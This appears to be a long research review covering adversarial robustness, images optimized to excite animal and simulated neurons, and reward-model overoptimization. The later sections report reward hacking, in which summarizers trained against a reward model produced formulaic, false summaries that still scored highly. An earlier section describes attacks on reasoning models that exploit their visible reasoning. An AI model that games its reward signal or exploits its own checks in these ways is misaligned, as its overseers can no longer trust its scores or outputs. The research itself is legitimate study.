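Even for pictures, a robust model may not learn human concepts, as the title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) indicates. Protection against one kind of change also need not extend to others. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which shifting the hue and saturation of images, without changing their brightness, cut some networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%, although a person would still recognise the objects.

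Crawford and colleagues measured how much adversarial training changes each weakness. To manipulate a CIFAR-10 network's features, an attacker had to change each pixel by an average of 0.013 if the network was trained normally and 0.051 if it was adversarially trained, about four times as much. Adversarial training also gave some protection against bugs. Another method, which makes a network's error less sensitive to small changes in its weights, reduced the share of bugs at 3/255 from about 40% to 16%, but the change needed to manipulate features stayed at 0.013. General smoothing methods may therefore reduce bugs, but protecting features requires someone to specify what the network should ignore.

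Removing the faint patterns from the training photographs is not enough to make a network robust to larger attacks. Ilyas and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 that contained mainly the features a robust network uses, and found that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the network withstood 42.2% of attacks of size 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for a network trained adversarially. They found that the new network had again learned non-robust features, this time from the robust images.

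### How far robustness has come

The standard measure is RobustBench, a public ranking that tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. In July 2026 Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared its 186 adversarially trained entries with ordinary classifiers. These were the most robust networks on three collections of photographs:

| Collection | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on ordinary images | Best ordinary classifier |
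|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

Some of the gap in ordinary accuracy comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared only networks of identical design, adversarial training still lowered accuracy by an average of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the test. That fits the idea that robust training stops networks from using patterns that do predict labels. The newest network in the ranking dates from 2024, so the lack of progress since then may be partly due to a loss of interest in the benchmark.

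Bartoldson and colleagues tried to find out how far more computing power could take the method. They trained hundreds of combinations of network size, amount of data and data quality on CIFAR-10, and fitted formulas such as

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the network's error, N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E stays the same. The researchers used the formulas to choose efficient settings and trained a network that reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 3 percentage points above the previous record.

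The same formulas predicted in 2024 that accuracy on CIFAR-10 images attacked with changes of up to 8/255 would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfect training data. Matching people would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times what Bartoldson and colleagues' best network needed. That many operations would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. This estimate supports Yudkowsky's prediction that realistic amounts of computing power alone would not remove the flaws. Christiano was also partly right, since robustness improved steadily with larger networks and more data.

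The predicted ceiling almost exactly matches an estimate of human accuracy on the same attacked images, which makes it less of a failure. Three members of Bartoldson's team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the team's best network had misclassified, and on average they got about 64% right. If people would also have recognized every image the network got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%. The team judged that 727 of the images no longer showed their original class. Some had become unclear, but in 39% of the 727 the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class. The image often plainly showed that class, so an attack within the permitted 8/255 could turn a picture of one animal into a picture of another.

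On those images the network's answer was arguably correct and the label out of date. Leaving them out raises the network's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The study is small, and because the attacks targeted the network, it doesn't show how people would do against images optimized to fool them. But the remaining gap of 17 points is large for photographs this simple, especially since the changes usually leave the object recognizable.

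### Giving a model more time to think

Language models can check an input in ways that an image classifier can't. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and developers can let it write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how long the models reasoned. The researchers did no adversarial training for these tasks. In many cases the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, although some attacks still worked.

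This is the best support so far for the claim that errors fade when a system has more chances to check. It also avoids the main difficulty with adversarial training, which is having to specify in advance which changes the models should ignore. But these attacks mostly try to make a model break its instructions, and a model that resists them might not resist inputs optimized to be as attractive to it as possible.

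*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested several models, including ones that read images, against attackers with full access to the network, and found that extra reasoning helped most when the model was already fairly robust. The paper suggests that a model can use reasoning to apply an instruction such as "ignore commands hidden in the picture" only if the attacked picture still resembles its training data. When the attackers had to make smaller changes, less robust models began to benefit as well. Reasoning therefore seems to add to robust perception more than it replaces it.

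Longer reasoning can even make a model easier to attack. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that longer reasoning improves robustness in smaller, openly available models. But when attackers could see the intermediate steps, robustness fell consistently as the reasoning grew longer, because each additional step gave them something else to exploit. A company can hide a model's reasoning from its users, at least partly. But an AI looking for the plan it rates highest might end up searching for persuasive inputs inside the model, where no such barrier would separate the search from the reasoning meant to check it.

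## Optimized images in brains and in human perception

Optimized images can excite CaffeNet more than any photograph does, which might be a flaw peculiar to artificial networks. It isn't peculiar to them if neurons in an animal's brain also respond more to an optimized image than to any natural one. Because animals want things and CaffeNet doesn't, researchers can also test whether animals seek out the images that excite their visual neurons most. If an animal ignores those images, strong neural activity is a poor guide to what it wants, and the images that most excite a classifier are weak evidence of what an AI would want.

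### Images evolved for monkey neurons

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, ran XDream on real neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of six macaques. This late stage of the visual system helps to recognize objects. Each monkey kept its eyes on a spot while images appeared for a tenth of a second each, and electrodes counted the electrical pulses, or spikes, that followed. The search began with 40 grey textures. After each round, the program kept the ten best image codes and bred 30 new ones, for up to 250 rounds over one to three hours.

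Ponce and colleagues ran 46 such experiments, each on a single neuron or a small cluster, and the response to the evolving images rose significantly in 45 of them. They then compared the strongest response to an evolved image with the strongest response to a natural one. The two differed significantly in 25 of the 46 experiments, and the response to the evolved image was stronger in 24 of those.

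Many of the evolved images were somewhat related to what the neuron normally responded to, though they were not lifelike. Out of 2,550 natural images, one neuron responded most to those of monkeys' faces and torsos. Three runs of the search on this neuron each produced a brown shape topped by a smaller, rounder pink or brown patch with dark spots. For a site that responded most to monkey faces, the search produced two large black dots side by side on tan, and for a site that responded most to scenes, it produced straight-edged shapes. Other evolved images did not resemble any identifiable object.

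To test whether the images were informative, Ponce and colleagues looked for photographs that an artificial network encoded similarly to an evolved image, and showed the same neurons these and less similar photographs. The most similar photographs drew the strongest responses, though still weaker ones than the evolved images, as one would expect if the evolved images were exaggerations. Ponce and colleagues suggest that a neuron's response may rise along some axis that separates things in the animal's world, and that the evolved images lie further along it than anything the animal would normally see. This is similar to peak shift, in which an animal responds most strongly to a stimulus more extreme than the one it was trained to respond to.

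The natural maximum is less certain here than for CaffeNet, because Ponce and colleagues compared the evolved images with far fewer pictures, from about a hundred to 2,550. For some of the 24 winning images, a photograph the monkey never saw might therefore have produced a stronger response.

In *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021) ran more than 250 similar searches in two monkeys, at three stages of the visual system. Their reference images were ones they had picked because the site responded strongly to them. This table gives the share of experiments in which the evolved images did significantly better:

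| Stage | Monkey A | Monkey B |
|---|---|---|
| Early (border of areas V1 and V2) | 96.6% | 88.6% |
| Middle (area V4) | 78.6% | 66.7% |
| Late (inferotemporal cortex) | 61.4% | 55.0% |

In artificial networks, XDream's margin was widest in the later layers before the output, so the brain seems to show the opposite trend. But the search was slower at the late stage, taking about 17 rounds to reach half the final response, compared with 10 to 12 at the early stage, so longer sessions might have narrowed the difference.

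Rose and colleagues also measured how simple each image was by how far a computer could compress it. The evolved images were simpler than about 94% of ordinary photographs, and simpler than images evolved for units in AlexNet, a close relative of CaffeNet. Like the red rod, they seem to leave out most of what a natural scene contains.

### Images designed with a model of the brain

Researchers can run the search on an artificial network instead of on the animal. They train the network to predict a neuron's responses, use gradients to find an image that maximizes the predicted response, and then show that image to the animal.

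In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo designed images to activate monkey neurons in area V4. As MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* explains, they matched five to 40 neurons at a time to nodes in a network trained to recognize objects, then used the network to design images for chosen neurons. These images did not resemble natural objects, and they made the neurons about 40% more active on average than natural images did. In a harder test, the researchers tried to excite one neuron without exciting its neighbours. For most of the neurons they tested, the neighbours' activity rose only a little.

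The "natural" images in this work appear to have been 640 grey pictures of computer-rendered objects, such as chairs, faces and fruit, pasted onto random backgrounds. This description comes from *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, which seems to use the same recordings, taken from three monkeys. The 40% gain over these pictures could be smaller against a large collection of real photographs.

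Walker, Sinz and colleagues made a closer comparison in mice in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most* (2019). They recorded more than 2,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex of each of five awake mice while the animals saw 5,000 natural images. Overnight they trained a network on the responses and used it to optimize an image for each of 150 neurons per mouse. Over the following days they showed the mice these images while recording the same neurons. The optimized images contained sharp corners, checkerboards, curved strokes and irregular dotted textures, although textbooks describe neurons in this area as detectors of simple edges.

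For one of the mice, Walker and colleagues also used the network to search 5,000 new photographs for the patch it predicted would excite each neuron most. The patches were matched to the optimized images in size, position and contrast. Of the 150 neurons, 114 responded more to the optimized image, 52 of them significantly, while 11 responded significantly more to the natural patch. The optimized image also excited 102 neurons more than the whole photograph containing the patch did, 62 of them significantly.

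The best natural patches looked very much like the optimized images. In the network's predictions, an average of two in 5,000 photographs reached three quarters of the response to the optimized image, so these neurons respond most to images only slightly beyond what mice could already see. A neuron can also have more than one optimal image. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) describes sets of varied images that all strongly excite the same mouse neuron. Artificial variants that differed less from the original optimum, but in random directions, produced only about 55% as much response.

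### Small changes that excite a neuron

The monkey and mouse searches all used a generator or a method that favours smooth pictures, which limited the images they could find. An adversarial attack can add any pattern to an ordinary photograph, as long as the change is small. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tried such an attack on neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex. Over six days, they used an artificial network to design small changes to photographs, recorded the neurons' responses, and retrained the network on those responses.

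For each of 17 recording sites, the researchers altered photographs from a category that the site responded to weakly. These made the sites fire 310 times per second on average, compared with 216 for photographs from the category that each site responded to most. The altered photographs usually did not look like that preferred category.

The ratio of 310 to 216 is about 1.4, but it isn't a relative activation, because 216 is the average response to the favourite category, not the response to its best member. The changes to the images were also small. Guo and colleagues squared the change in every colour value, added up the squares and took the square root, and they limited the result to 10. Turning about 33 pixels from black to white would reach that limit.

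By the same measure, units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive to small changes as the monkey's neurons. Units in adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons. The neurons could be more sensitive than measured, since the attack relied on an imperfect model of them.

This seems to conflict with how reliably monkeys see. In *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, Lonnqvist and Machiraju reply that a system can be robust even if its individual neurons are not, and that robust neurons don't guarantee a robust system. They assume the attacks did not fool the monkey about what the picture showed. If so, the brain must read the object's category from many neurons at once. An attack that adds 200 spikes per second to one of a hundred neurons raises the group's average by only 2 spikes per second.

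Similarly, strong activation of one unit doesn't show that the whole system wants the image. Even in an animal, an image can drive one part of the visual system past its natural maximum without changing the animal's judgment or choices. However, a search can target more than one neuron. When Ponce and colleagues evolved images to raise the average response across an electrode array with up to 32 sites, firing rose at 61%, 93% and 99.5% of the individual sites in three monkeys. This is easier than exciting a random selection of neurons, because neighbouring neurons often respond to similar things.

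### A simulated face area

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, used a computer model to search for images that would excite the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds more to faces than to other objects. The model, TRIBE v2, is a network that predicts brain-scan signals from the internal activity of another network that processes video. The search raised predicted activity in the face area while holding down the average across the rest of the cortex.

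All five runs produced eye-like shapes, noses or jaw outlines. The best optimized image had a predicted response of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 predicted for a photograph of a face. Bladon and Bent did not measure any brain activity.

There are other reasons not to take "four times" literally. Bladon and Bent used a single photographic portrait, which they turned grey and presented to a video model as a frozen clip, and another portrait might have scored higher. The ratio also depends on the baseline. Measured from the score for random noise, about −0.02, the optimized image scores 3.6 times as high as the photograph. Most importantly, models of the brain make less accurate predictions for images they help to design. According to MIT News, the V4 model was nearly 90% accurate on natural images but only about 54% accurate on synthetic ones. The optimized image could therefore be a supernormal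 stimulus for TRIBE v2 but not for a face area.

*Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images or synthetically generated images* (2023) measured human brain responses. The researchers built a model from the responses of eight volunteers, then used it to generate synthetic images and to choose, from 72,000 photographs, those it predicted would activate a brain region most. The activity they then observed matched the targeted patterns well. This supports using models to choose images for human brains, but it doesn't confirm Bladon and Bent's figure, which comes from a different model.

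### People looking at images made for machines

Experiments on human perception mostly measure judgment, since people can report what they see. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, reasoned that an alteration that fools many networks might also fool people. They gave each of ten networks a first stage that blurs a picture toward its edges, roughly as the eye does, and then altered photographs to fool all ten at once. 38 people saw the pictures for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of random patterns, and had to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

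The alterations influenced which label people chose. Noise alone can make a picture harder to recognize, so the experiment included two controls:

- In some trials the researchers turned the alteration upside down before adding it, which kept the amount of noise almost the same but put the pattern in the wrong place.
- In others neither label was correct. An aeroplane altered to look like a dog to the networks might appear in a session about cats and dogs, to test whether the pattern pushed people towards "dog".

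Elsayed and colleagues changed pixels by 32 of 256 brightness levels, four times the usual limit in tests on CIFAR-10. They chose this size so that people would notice the change but still see the original animal if given unlimited time. An error that appears at a glance and disappears with a longer look fits the view that only perception is brittle.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 of the regular patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool a network. They asked which of two labels the network had given each image, with no time limit. People picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did better than chance on 45 of the 48 images. In another version, people chose from all 48 labels to say what each picture was, and they agreed with the network more often than chance on 81% of the images.

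People found some meaning even in the images that look like static. When they had to match a label such as "robin" to one of eight static images, they chose the image the machine had given that label more often than chance, and this held for all eight labels. Many of these images contain a small, faint object near the centre that is visible on close inspection. Nguyen and colleagues' static may therefore not be purely a by-product.

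But in a forced choice, even a weak resemblance can decide the answer. Someone who has to say whether an orange blob is a bagel or a pinwheel will probably say "bagel" without thinking that it is one. Zhou and Firestone partly addressed this by offering the machine's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel", and people still agreed with the first choice more often than chance on 71% of the images. This shows that people can find the cue the network used, but not that the cue would make them as confident as the network was.

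### Robust networks that change what people see

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) obtained much stronger effects by using adversarially trained networks to design the changes. Online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories. The changes were limited to 30 on the scale Guo and colleagues used, or about 20 brightness levels per colour value if spread evenly over the picture.

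Image changes designed with an ordinary network hardly affected people. With a robust network of the same design, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph from the target category, with the same limit on the size of the change, had no effect. Changes designed with the robust network also succeeded 55% of the time on pictures from the internet and social media.

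This effect stayed largely the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, whereas Elsayed and colleagues' effect depended on a brief glance. People were still somewhat harder to fool than machines, and typically needed a change about twice as large as a second robust network did for the same disruption.

These people may not have made a mistake. If a small change gives a picture of a dog the visible features of a cat, "cat" may be the best description of the new picture. Bartoldson and colleagues met the same problem when attacks on their best network produced images that plainly showed another animal. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what robust networks have learned than about human gullibility. What they have learned is evidently close to what people use to tell animals apart, which strengthens the case that adversarial training turns by-products into exaggerations.

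The same approach can make pictures easier to recognize. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used robust networks to strengthen the features of a picture's true category for people learning difficult visual tasks, such as telling apart similar natural categories, tissue samples under a microscope, or close-up photographs of skin. They also used the networks to estimate how hard each picture would be, and chose the training pictures accordingly. The learners then categorized images more accurately when tested.

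An enhanced picture of this kind is the closest human counterpart to the red rod, because it exaggerates a feature that does indicate the category. But it is meant to help people judge correctly, and a learner who finds it easier to classify won't necessarily prefer it to an ordinary picture.

### Whether animals seek the images

None of the recordings in monkeys or mice tested whether the animals wanted to see the images that excited their neurons. The monkeys in Rose and colleagues' searches earned water or juice for keeping their eyes on a small target, whatever appeared on the screen. No one let them choose between an evolved image and a photograph, or work to see an image again. It is unclear whether anyone has published such an experiment.

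Rose and colleagues came closest, with a separate test of where monkeys look. They showed the two monkeys 5,223 photographs for a second each and cut out the patch around the first place the monkey looked. They used AlexNet to measure how similar these patches were to the evolved images. For one monkey, similarity was 0.47 for patches it had looked at and 0.42 for comparison patches it had not. For the other, the figures were 0.46 and 0.41. Rose and colleagues conclude that the evolved images contain features that matter to the animal's behaviour.

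The numbers support a weaker conclusion. Rose and colleagues also made scrambled versions of the evolved images by shuffling the codes behind them. These had a similarity of 0.44 to the patches the monkeys looked at and 0.39 to the others, a gap of 0.05, the same as for the unscrambled images. The evolved images resembled the photographs more than the scrambled ones did, but by the same amount whether or not the monkeys had looked at the patch. The content of the images is better evidence, because both the evolved images and the patches the monkeys looked at were more likely to contain something that a network labelled as an animal. But monkeys may well look at animals for reasons unrelated to how strongly any one neuron fires.

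This gap matters because the analogy with gulls depends on linking neural activity to behaviour. Ross-Smith counted pecks without recording neurons. The monkey studies did record them, but didn't offer the animals choices. Nobody yet knows whether an animal would make an effort to see an image that raises a visual neuron's response by 40%.

An experimenter could find out by showing a monkey an evolved image next to the photograph that most excites the same neuron, and measuring how long the monkey looks at each or how hard it works to see each again. A monkey might stare at any strange picture, so the experiment would need a control for novelty. An image evolved for a different neuron would work, because it is just as strange but shouldn't excite the neuron under study as much.

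If monkeys worked to see the images that excited their own neurons, it would seem much safer to infer a want from a strong response. If they ignored the images, that would be evidence against inferring wants from a classifier's units, but it would weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's argument less. This is because neurons in the visual cortex help an animal identify things, while the argument is about whatever ranks the options. In an animal, that ranking probably involves other parts of the brain.

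*Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) generated images to maximize the response of models of the amygdala, a brain region involved in processing emotions. A strong response there could mean fear as easily as desire, so researchers would have to let people choose among the images to find out which ones attract them.

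## What reward models and AI judges score highest

A reward model's scores predict which of two answers people would prefer, so its highest-scoring inputs bear more directly on trained preferences than a classifier's do. A reward model takes in a text and outputs a number, so it isn't an agent. But developers train language models to produce text that scores highly, so here, unlike with CaffeNet, an AI system writes the optimized inputs.

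When a reward model gives bad text a high score, it may have represented the text incorrectly, for example by treating a false summary as accurate, or it may have represented the text correctly and scored it highly anyway. The score alone doesn't show which happened, so the evidence has to be indirect. Useful evidence includes whether the model detects similar faults in ordinary text, whether the bad text has more of something people reward, and whether a second model trained on the same data gives the text a similar score.

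### From comparisons to a score

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. They paid people to read a post and pick the better of two summaries, and collected about 65,000 comparisons. To make the reward model, they took a language model that could already write summaries and added a final layer that outputs one number, the score r.

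Training relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the scores of two answers, A and B, into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 point raises the probability for the higher-scoring response to 73%, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88%. The training error is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the response the person chose. If the model puts A ahead by 2 points and the person chose A, the error is 0.13. If the person chose B, the error is 2.13, and gradient descent then narrows A's lead.

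The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave all the predictions the same. The ratio called relative activation therefore has no fixed meaning for a reward model, and the gap in points is the better measure. Comparisons also set no upper limit on the score. When people always prefer A to B, training can keep reducing the error by widening the gap. Like the animals in peak shift experiments, the model learns by contrast, and its data doesn't show when further improvement should stop raising the score.

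The second stage trains a language model against the finished reward model. The language model writes a summary y of a post x, and a reinforcement learning procedure makes summaries with a high total more probable:

total = r(x, y) − λ log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model now gives the summary, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this stage. The second term penalizes summaries that have become much more probable than they were. Without the λ, the term's average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new model from the old one, measured in nats. If every summary the new model writes is e² (about 7.4) times as probable as before, the divergence is 2 nats.

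### Summaries pushed too far

Moderate optimization worked well. People preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries over the post writers' own 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize against a reward model by training several summarization models against an earlier one, with weaker and weaker penalties for drifting from the starting model. People's ratings rose at first and then fell, although the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually, people preferred the summaries it scored lower. The most extreme model in this test had drifted about 250 nats from its starting point, compared with 14 to 18 for the study's final models.

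The extreme model's summaries nearly all follow one pattern. They begin with someone stubbornly putting something off or refusing to change despite a reasonable compromise. A row of question marks follows, then a misspelt claim that this is harming several areas of life, and finally swearing and a plea for help. The model used this pattern for a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and a man who wanted to take up gymnastics.

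The high scores seem to come partly from a failure to detect false claims. The same compromise and the same wider harm appear in post after post, so many of these claims are presumably false. Yet reward models of this size usually score false claims lower in ordinary prose. When the researchers swapped people's roles in a summary, the final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the correct version higher 92.9% of the time.

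The pattern also exaggerates what readers want from a summary. The odd summaries state the problem, what the writer has tried and what advice they need, whether or not the post did. The reward models also favoured length. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges. Like the red rod shown to gull chicks, the odd summaries probably combine exaggerated real cues with features that exploit reward-model errors no ordinary summary would have revealed.

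### How true quality rises and falls

Human ratings are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" score as the true quality of an answer. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, mostly on 90,000 of these pairs. Finally, they optimized answers to score highly on the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

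They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, without a penalty on drift in most runs. The other, best-of-n selection, changes no parameters. The language model writes n answers to a question, and the program keeps the one with the highest score from the smaller reward model. Both methods produce answers distributed differently from the starting model's, and Gao and colleagues measured the difference as d, the square root of the KL divergence. They found that one formula described the gold score for each method:

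| Method | True quality | Peak at d = | Quality at the peak | Gain gone at d = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | α/2β | α²/4β | α/β |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β log d) | e^(α/β − 1) | βe^(α/β − 1) | e^(α/β) |

Quality is 0 for the starting model's average answer. The constant α sets how much quality each unit of distance adds before the reward model's flaws matter, and β sets how quickly those flaws reduce the gain. Both constants depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n, the slope of the formula is α − 2βd. Quality peaks where the slope is zero, at d = α/(2β), and all the gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, and the gain lasts until e, or about 2.7, times the distance of the peak.

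For best-of-n selection, the divergence follows directly from n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With 16 answers this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats, so d is about 1.35. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, picking the best of 16 raises true quality by 1.35 × (1 − 0.27), or about 0.99. The gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers it falls to 1.16, but it would take about 200 billion answers to erase it completely. Best-of-n is a mild form of search, and the first few answers bring most of the benefit.

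Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Distance from the original model is a poor way to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning drifts much further for the same improvement. In their experiments, a penalty on drift had the same effect on true quality as stopping the training earlier.

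The same rise and fall appears in methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers and found that the formula from reinforcement learning fitted these rates well. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the results support the rise and fall more strongly than the exact formula.

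A simple theory of errors can't explain the fall in quality. In the earlier example with a million options, true quality and error were independent and followed bell curves, and the top-scoring option was still better than average. Gao and colleagues prove that under these assumptions, true quality always rises by a fixed fraction of any increase in the score. In their experiments quality eventually fell, so the errors can't have met these assumptions.

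They attribute most of the fall to answers that lie outside the reward model's training distribution. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length and keep doing so after extra length stops helping. Such a model would be detecting a real cue correctly but rewarding too much of it. The researchers had seen optimized models give very long answers when short ones would have been better.

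One of their published examples looks more like a misreading. A reward model with 12 million parameters ranked a sponge first among 10 answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 100 answers, it ranked a grammatical sentence about a tornado first, scoring it 0.90 and the sponge 0.23. The gold model gave the tornado −0.34 and the sponge 0.48. The small model probably couldn't solve the riddle and scored the answers by how they sounded.

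Larger reward models had a smaller β, as expected if the errors come from limited understanding. This favours the view that only perception is brittle, which predicts fewer errors as systems improve. But the larger models were also closer in size to the gold model, which had the same design, so they may have become more like that one judge rather than better judges in general. Training on more comparisons also helped, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit formula for this effect.

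Developers can also collect fresh comparisons as the language model changes and train a new reward model each time. Gao and colleagues calculated that covering a distance d in k equal rounds adds βd log k to the final quality, or about 1.4βd for four rounds. They assumed the constants stay the same across rounds and didn't test the result. If it holds, new data can offset much of the loss described by β, because each reward model only has to judge answers fairly close to those it learned from.

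### Rare answers with enormous errors

The penalty on drift is supposed to keep a language model near answers that its reward model can judge. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask when it fails. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The three write the score as U = V + X, where V is an answer's true value and X is the reward model's error.

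Their answer depends on how rare very large errors are among the starting model's responses. The errors are heavy-tailed if, as t grows, the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed if it shrinks at least as fast as some exponential.

Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed. The starting model then gives an answer with an error above 1,000 once in a billion times. If training raised that to once in a hundred and changed nothing else, the average score would rise by at least 10 points, with a penalty of 0.15 nats. If training instead produced errors above a million once in 100,000 times, the average score would also rise by at least 10 points, but the penalty would be only 0.0003 nats. In the second case, 99,999 out of 100,000 answers come from the same distribution as before, so true quality has hardly changed.

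This doesn't work with a light tail. If the chance of an error above t is e^−t, either change requires about 10 nats of drift, because enormous errors start out so improbable that making them even slightly common is a huge drift.

Kwa and colleagues prove both cases in general. If the errors are heavy-tailed and true value is light-tailed, some models get an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and being no more useful than it was. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then the true value of the best possible model rises without limit as the penalty weakens. The first result doesn't show that training would find the models it describes.

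They then tested two openly available reward models. A 1.4-billion-parameter model scored strings of random tokens, and Starling 7B-alpha scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

Random samples seldom include extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for strings that Starling scored highly. The best string they found scored only about 2 points above the chat model's average, and the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A model that gave this string as 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. With the same divergence, best-of-n selection could choose the highest-scoring of 1.7 million answers. A stronger search might have found higher scores.

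Light-tailed errors alone would not explain why true quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true value are not independent. In one of their examples, a reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large errors on middling ones. The highest scores then go to middling answers, and more optimization doesn't help. Real reward models may be worse, if the features that produce the largest errors also make an answer bad. The repetitive complaints about landlords and roommates fit that description.

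### Every one-word answer

All these searches could have missed the true maximum. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* by limiting answers to one token and testing them all. They had each of ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code.

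The highest-scoring answers were mostly ordinary words. One Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest, at 4.56, followed by "felicity", with "wonder", "hope" and "joy" scoring nearly as high. A Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The only real surprise among the top words was "sonder", coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.

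The two models differed more on the worst answers. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs, "Hitler", and words for sexual violence and murder. The Llama-based model gave its lowest score to a fragment of computer code and its second lowest to "homosexuals".

Christian and colleagues compared the models with visitors to a website, who had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and ideas from Wikipedia. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Between pairs of reward models, τ averaged 0.55, which means that two models would order a random pair of items the same way about 78% of the time. Between a reward model and the visitors, it averaged 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another *Gödel, Escher,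 Bach*, a book about minds and mathematics. The visitors' favourite was "Universe", which the models ranked 320th on average.

The models had little to misread in answers this short, and their scores depended on the question. When the researchers asked for the *worst* thing ever, words with negative meanings scored higher. The odd results therefore mostly reflect what the models learned to value. The visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th out of more than 7,000 items, while the models' average rank was 6,591. Christian and colleagues suggest that names of minority groups often appeared in training answers that people had rejected as offensive, so the models learned to mark down the names. In one model, "Jews" lowered the score whether the question was about the greatest thing or the worst, so the low score can't reflect how well the word answered the question.

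This supports part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because the training comparisons were consistent with both "avoid insults" and "avoid mentioning these groups", and the models learned some of each. But the highest-scoring words were not strange, even though the search covered every possibility.

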